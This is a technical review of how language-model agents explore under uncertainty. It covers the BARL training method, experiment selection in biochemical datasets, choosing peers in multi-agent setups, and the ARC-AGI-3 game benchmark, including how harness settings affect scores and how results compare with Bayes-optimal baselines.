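*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive objective to mathematical reasoning. Here, an action is a piece of written reasoning, and exploring means trying one approach, dropping it and going back to try another. This team is different from the one that compared language models with people.

Their method, BARL, treats each of several candidate answers as a hypothesis about the task. During training, a program measures how much each step of reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. It also works out what that progress would have been if a particular candidate had been correct. The weight of candidate $M$ after some steps is proportional to

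$$p(M\mid\text{reasoning so far})\;\prod_t \exp\!\big(-\beta\,|r_t-r_M(s_t,a_t)|\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the actual progress at step $t$, $r_M$ is the progress predicted by candidate $M$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a candidate.

Suppose the model's reasoning gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. The latest step should have produced progress of 0.4 if A were correct and none if B were, and it produced none. With $\beta=5$, A's weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.24, so training now favours switching to an approach that leads to B.

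Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent that responds to what it finds can outperform one that can't, by an amount that grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If four answers are equally likely, an agent with a fixed plan for one of them succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent that learns when an answer is wrong can try them in turn until it succeeds. The example assumes that the agent receives this feedback and has time to use it. When the trained model solves a new problem, it isn't told whether a step made progress, so it has to judge this from its own text.

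They also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive to backtrack, since it can memorise the training answers. This is convincing for an agent that repeatedly sees the same problems. But on a varied set of problems, rewarding only the correct final answer already encourages the model to check a doubtful step if the check prevents an error, so the contrast they draw is probably weaker in practice than in the theory.

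In a synthetic test, the model had to repeat a symbol from its prompt exactly three times, and the test symbols differed from those in training. With ordinary training, the model memorised the old solutions, whereas with BARL it learned to rule out options and switch. On mathematics benchmarks, BARL did better than two other training methods with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It also needed fewer tokens, by up to 39% compared with one method and up to 50% compared with the other.

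How often a model reflected on its work did not correlate strongly with its performance, so phrases such as "let's reconsider" are poor evidence that a model is exploring well. As in Sokoban, the problem statement contains all the information an ideal reasoner needs, so success on these problems doesn't show that the model would try an unfamiliar arm in a bandit.

### The missing Bayes-optimal baseline

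Both bandit studies measure their trained models against UCB, and the other three mainly compare one kind of training with another. None of the five uses a computed Bayes-optimal policy as its main standard.

This matters most in short tasks. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as the upper limit on performance, but in their 20-armed bandits the two larger Gemma 2 models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. UCB must use the first 20 rounds to try each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute the result to the short horizon. The result also means that closeness to UCB is a poor measure of optimal exploration in a task this short.

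Training allows a better comparison with Bayes-optimal agents, because experimenters who generate the training tasks know which prior the ideal trained agent would have. Mikulik and colleagues relied on this when they tested small LSTM networks.

A similar test for a language model could use two-armed bandits with uniform priors. The training tasks could last between 5 and 100 rounds, with the length stated in the prompt, and the test could use lengths left out of training. A model that had learned to value information would adjust its exploration to each new length, as the optimal policy does, while one that had only learned to try each arm a few times would explore the same amount at every length.

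## How do agents explore in tasks larger than a bandit?

In a bandit, the agent knows the rules and only has to learn how much reward each arm gives. A pull never changes the arms, its result is visible at once, and a bad pull wastes only one round. In other tasks, an action can lead to a new state, bring reward only many steps later, or do irreversible damage. The agent may also not know what its actions do or what counts as success. Hutter defined AIXI for this general case.

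The table shows how three tasks that researchers have given to recent models differ from the five-button bandit.

| Task | Options in each round | Do actions change the situation? | Does the agent know the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-button bandit | 5 buttons | No | Yes |
| Choosing laboratory experiments | 301 to 159,129 candidates | No | Yes |
| Consulting other agents | The other agents | Yes, in the full version | Partly |
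| ARC-AGI-3 games | A few keys, or a click on one of 4,096 cells | Yes | No |

### Choosing experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on choosing experiments from seven published datasets. The datasets cover proteins, short peptides, chemical reactions, metal catalysts and materials for solar cells. In one task, the agent searches for the best reaction conditions among 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands, 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. It picks five combinations in each of ten rounds, and a program looks up the results. In the largest task, it can test 100 of 159,129 protein variants.

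This is a bandit with far more arms than pulls, so the agent has to use each result to predict how similar candidates would do. Some baselines use a statistical model to predict each candidate's result and estimate how uncertain that prediction is, then choose a candidate with a rule such as greedy, UCB or posterior sampling. Another baseline, directed evolution, ignores uncertainty and randomly changes one component of the best candidate so far.

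Language models with reasoning closed about three quarters of the gap between random choice and the best statistical method. They beat that method on two of the seven datasets, but no version of the models was decisively better than the average statistical baseline across all seven.

Akke and colleagues also compared what the models wrote with what they chose. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, and they usually acted on it: 94% of the ideas for exploration included at least one ingredient or setting that the model then selected. A second language model rated how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared this rating with three measures of the chosen experiments:

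- novelty, the share of components that differ from the most similar candidate already tested,
- rarity, how seldom the agent has used the chosen components before,
- coverage gain, how many components the agent is trying for the first time.

After correction for the stage of the campaign, intention was not correlated with novelty or rarity and was only weakly correlated with coverage gain. A model could follow its plan and still explore little. For example, if it changes only the ligand in its best reaction so far, it has tried something new, but the novelty is just 0.2.

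The models with reasoning also avoided uncertain candidates more than any baseline that used predictions, including greedy. Akke and colleagues measured this by fitting a formula similar to the one that Zhang and colleagues used for bandits, with one weight for predicted results and another for uncertainty. This measure depends on a generic statistical model, which is most uncertain about candidates unlike those already tested, even though a chemist might be quite sure that some of these would fail. But chemical knowledge can't explain the pattern, because it was the same when the prompt replaced all the chemistry with unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

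### What an uncertainty tool changed

In another version, the agent could call a tool that ran the statistical model and ranked candidates by a rule the agent chose. With this tool, the intention to explore correlated with all three measures. The agent's attitude to uncertainty moved about halfway towards that of the uncertainty-based baselines, but its choices were only about as novel as the greedy strategy's. Its overall performance didn't reliably improve.

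Removing past results from the prompt had a larger effect. The agent could then learn from the data only through the tool, and its attraction to uncertain candidates rose to about the level of posterior sampling. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are "context-sticky", meaning they choose candidates close to those in the prompt. A one-sentence instruction to consider how each candidate would reduce uncertainty barely changed their choices. Context-stickiness also seems to explain why Karim and Keon's list of untried candidates helped their models, since the list put those candidates in the prompt. By contrast, in a space of 159,129 candidates, the agent has to think of the unfamiliar ones itself.

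In these results, the evidence that the models explore less than they should is weaker than the evidence that they explore less than they intend. Removing the history made the agent explore more but had mixed effects on performance. The score also rewards finding good candidates early, which on some datasets favours staying close to the first success. Akke and colleagues say that their Bayesian baselines aren't necessarily optimal.

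They also tested the agents' beliefs using the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues had applied to coin-like sequences. Under this property, a Bayesian's estimates shouldn't move in a predictable direction. A language model read each trace and estimated the probability the agent gave to each component being part of the best candidate. High estimates tended to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests that the agents had overreacted to earlier results.

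Measurement error alone can produce this pattern. If the reader overestimates a belief in one round by chance, its next estimate will usually be lower, even if the agent's belief hasn't changed. Akke and colleagues simulated a Bayesian agent and added such errors. The usual test wrongly found overreaction, with a slope of −0.035, while their corrected test gave a slope of 0.002, close to the true value of 0. All five language models still overreacted under the corrected test. So part of the problem in large tasks may be the models' beliefs, not only the value they place on information.

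Prior knowledge could also keep a model away from the best option. The best ligand for the reaction above is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while X-Phos is widely cited for such reactions. GPT-5.4 used CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its experiments when it knew the real names and in 48.5% when the prompt hid the chemistry. It often described CgMe-PPh as a possible high-value target for exploration but then didn't choose it.

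It may help to decide how much to explore in one step and choose the next candidate in another. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026) used one call to Llama 3.3 70B to weigh exploration against exploitation and another to propose the next candidate. Over 30 trials, this search was steadier than one that used a single call for both. It was competitive with standard methods at tuning a machine learning model but worse on a smooth mathematical function, where the first call wrongly classified slow progress as stagnation and shifted towards exploration.

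### Choosing whom to consult

Other agents are harder to learn about than chemicals because they can change. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple task in which the other agents stay the same. In each of 50 rounds, an agent gives an arithmetic question to one of two peers. Peer A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. The prompt shows how often the agent has asked each peer and how well each one did.

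Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs. The runs split into two groups. In one, the agent chose peer A nearly every time, and in the other it almost never did. UCB's runs formed a single group, where it mostly favoured the better peer. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models commit within the first few rounds and then don't reconsider, much like the suffix failures in the button task.

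The split affects the number of correct answers less than it appears to. Even if an agent asked each peer 25 questions, peer A would have more correct answers only about 72% of the time, so many careful agents would also end up preferring peer B. UCB with the standard bonus would pick peer A only about 30 times out of 50, which loses about 2 correct answers compared with always picking A. An agent that chose a peer by coin toss and never switched would lose 2.5 on average. A difference of half an answer in 50 rounds is weak evidence of which agent explores better.

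The runs in which the models almost never tried peer A are more informative. Peer B fails half the time, so an agent with no initial preference should try peer A soon after B fails. It would then have reason to drop A quickly only if A did badly on its first few questions. Choi and colleagues didn't compute the Bayes-optimal policy, although this is feasible for two peers and 50 rounds.

In the full version, several agents simultaneously choose whom to consult and revise their answers after each exchange. Asking a peer now can therefore affect what that peer knows later. Choi and colleagues model this as a game in which each agent sees only part of the state. Solving such games exactly is NEXP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general.

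The proposed remedy, MACE, leaves out most of this structure. Each agent chooses peers by running LinUCB on a few features of each one, such as its past success and how much its last answer differed from the agent's own. MACE outperformed existing ways of choosing peers. When the models instead received the same features and an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation, they often did worse than an agent that chose peers at random. Since LinUCB doesn't plan ahead, the gain shows that a simple exploration rule can help in a task with changing agents. It doesn't show how far either method is from the ideal.

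### Games without instructions

The strongest recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that looks much harder. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, made the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo action, or a click on one cell, depending on the game. The prompt includes an instruction to win but no explanation of the controls, the rules or what winning means. The agent has to find these out by trying things, and later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones.

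ARC Prize generally accepted a level only if a random agent would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game, also without instructions, and ARC Prize included the game only if at least two of them solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

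When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness (the program that runs the model and decides what it can see) and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own memory features.

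### How the score treats wasted actions

If a typical successful first-time player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Actions spent on finding out the rules count the same as those spent on winning. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model don't count at all.

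A 2025 preview of the benchmark instead ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A game could last up to 96,000 steps. The winning entry was a small image network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried a great many of them. This strategy would earn almost no credit under the current score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squared penalty favours analysing the screen and planning over trial and error.

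Exploring more than a level requires can still raise the total score, because later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that takes twice the human number of actions on the first level because it tests every control loses 5 points out of 100. If what it learns lets it match the human number on the last level instead of taking 1.5 times as many, it gains about 18.5 points. An ideal agent that knew the scoring rule would do this extra testing.

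But the model doesn't know the scoring rule. A Bayes-optimal agent that aimed only to win would have no reason to save actions unless using more of them reduced its chance of winning. It could rightly test every key several times and still score poorly. The benchmark therefore measures how few actions an agent uses, which isn't quite the same as how well it pursues the goal in its prompt.

ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for that level, where the agent could earn at most 4%. But the agent also can't reach the later levels, so a slow learner gets no credit for levels it would have played efficiently.

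### Why the harness matters

An agent that forgets what it has learned has to explore again. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two ways in which the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol forget. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote one-sixth as much text.

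ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra itself. The standard harness lets the model choose which notes to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

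Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest without it. The model's weights were the same, so the difference can't come from a better understanding of the value of information. Many actions that look like poor exploration on the standard harness may be attempts to recover information the model has lost. Agents that write their own summaries have the same problem.

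Comparisons between models therefore have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings for different providers are acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

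### Efficient exploration or strong prior knowledge?

On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

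An agent can save actions in at least two ways, by choosing tests that reveal more or by starting with better guesses about the rules, so that it needs fewer tests. Suppose the screen shows a coloured square in a maze. An agent that has seen thousands of maze games may press one key, see the square move and plan the rest of the route, while another may need ten presses to work out what the keys do. The first agent scores better even if both always choose the best test given what they know.

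A Bayesian agent can reasonably use a good prior. But an agent that relies on familiar rules could explore badly when the rules are new, so its score might poorly predict how it does on other tasks.

Training on similar games could provide such a prior. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, matched numbers to the right colours in a puzzle although the prompt hadn't explained the code. ARC-AGI-3 gives some protection because each game has to be new and the private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but developers could still train on many invented games in the same format. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors.

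Knowledge of the games can replace exploration. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible. In an earlier test, a harness designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Akke and colleagues checked whether models were relying on memorised answers. On an eighth dataset, about perovskites, all the models suggested one of the three best candidates in their first batch. They stopped doing so when the prompt hid the names but kept the chemical properties, and the researchers left the dataset out of their main results. A similar test would be useful for games. It could keep a game's look but change its rules, for example by making a familiar-looking key shrink the player. An agent that explores well would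 notice the surprise and test further, while one that relies on its prior would keep planning for the old rules.

Astra's notes show that it worked out rules during play. It recorded positions, controls and planned moves in its own compact notation. In a separate evaluation with code tools, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened in a maze game. So its score doesn't come only from recalling stored solutions. But the published results don't show how much of its advantage over people comes from better tests rather than better guesses or planning.

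The games also leave out two of the hardest parts of exploration, randomness and lasting harm. ARC Prize notes that the rules are deterministic, so when an action fails, the agent can rule out bad luck. In the five-button bandit, the best button fails 40% of the time, and the agent needs many presses to be confident which button is best. A model could score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still abandon the best button too early. Players can also restart a level, and some games allow them to undo a move, so a mistake wastes actions but does no lasting harm. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how agents handle traps, where AIXI may have good reason not to explore.

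### Why nobody can compute the ideal here

For a two-armed bandit, a researcher can write down the prior and compute the best choice for every possible record of pulls and rewards. Neither step is practical for ARC-AGI-3. A suitable prior would have to assign a probability to every game that ARC Prize's designers might invent. AIXI's universal prior would cover them all, but nobody can compute it.

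Even with an agreed prior, computing the Bayes-optimal policy would be infeasible. A screen with 4,096 cells and 16 colours has about $10^{4932}$ possible states. In a game where the agent can click any cell, there are about $10^{36}$ sequences of ten clicks. The reaction task has no changing state and only 1,728 candidates, but an agent can choose its first batch of five in about 128 trillion ways and would need a new plan for each possible set of results.

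Practical methods greatly simplify the problem. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) treats exploration in ARC-AGI-3 as a trade-off between acting quickly and learning more first, and reports that nobody had applied methods for planning over beliefs to the benchmark. Other agents express what they have learned as code. The agent in *Schema* (2026) learns the rules of unknown games by inferring programs. Its hypotheses are programs, like AIXI's, but AIXI weighs every program that fits the evidence. An agent that keeps only one program has no direct measure of which rules are still in doubt, so it may not know what to test next.

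The human baseline isn't optimal, since Astra needed about half as many actions. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions that would solve each game for someone who already knows the rules. An agent could use fewer only through luck or an error in the estimate. A Bayes-optimal agent will usually need more because it has to learn the rules first, so the actions an agent takes beyond this minimum include necessary exploration as well as waste.

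Researchers could identify some wasted actions without knowing what a Bayes-optimal agent would do. When the rules are deterministic, an agent learns nothing new by repeating an action it has already taken in the same state. Researchers could count these repeats in recorded games, provided the screen shows everything that affects the outcome.

Smaller games would allow an exact comparison. Suppose four keys move a player in four directions, and the agent knows from the prompt that all 24 ways of assigning keys to directions are equally likely. Pressing three different keys on open ground reveals what all four do. A good agent would also choose where to press them, so that the most likely mistakes add few steps. A program can work out the best plan for a small map. Researchers could then add noise, traps or hidden rules one at a time and see when a language model starts to do worse than the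 best plan.
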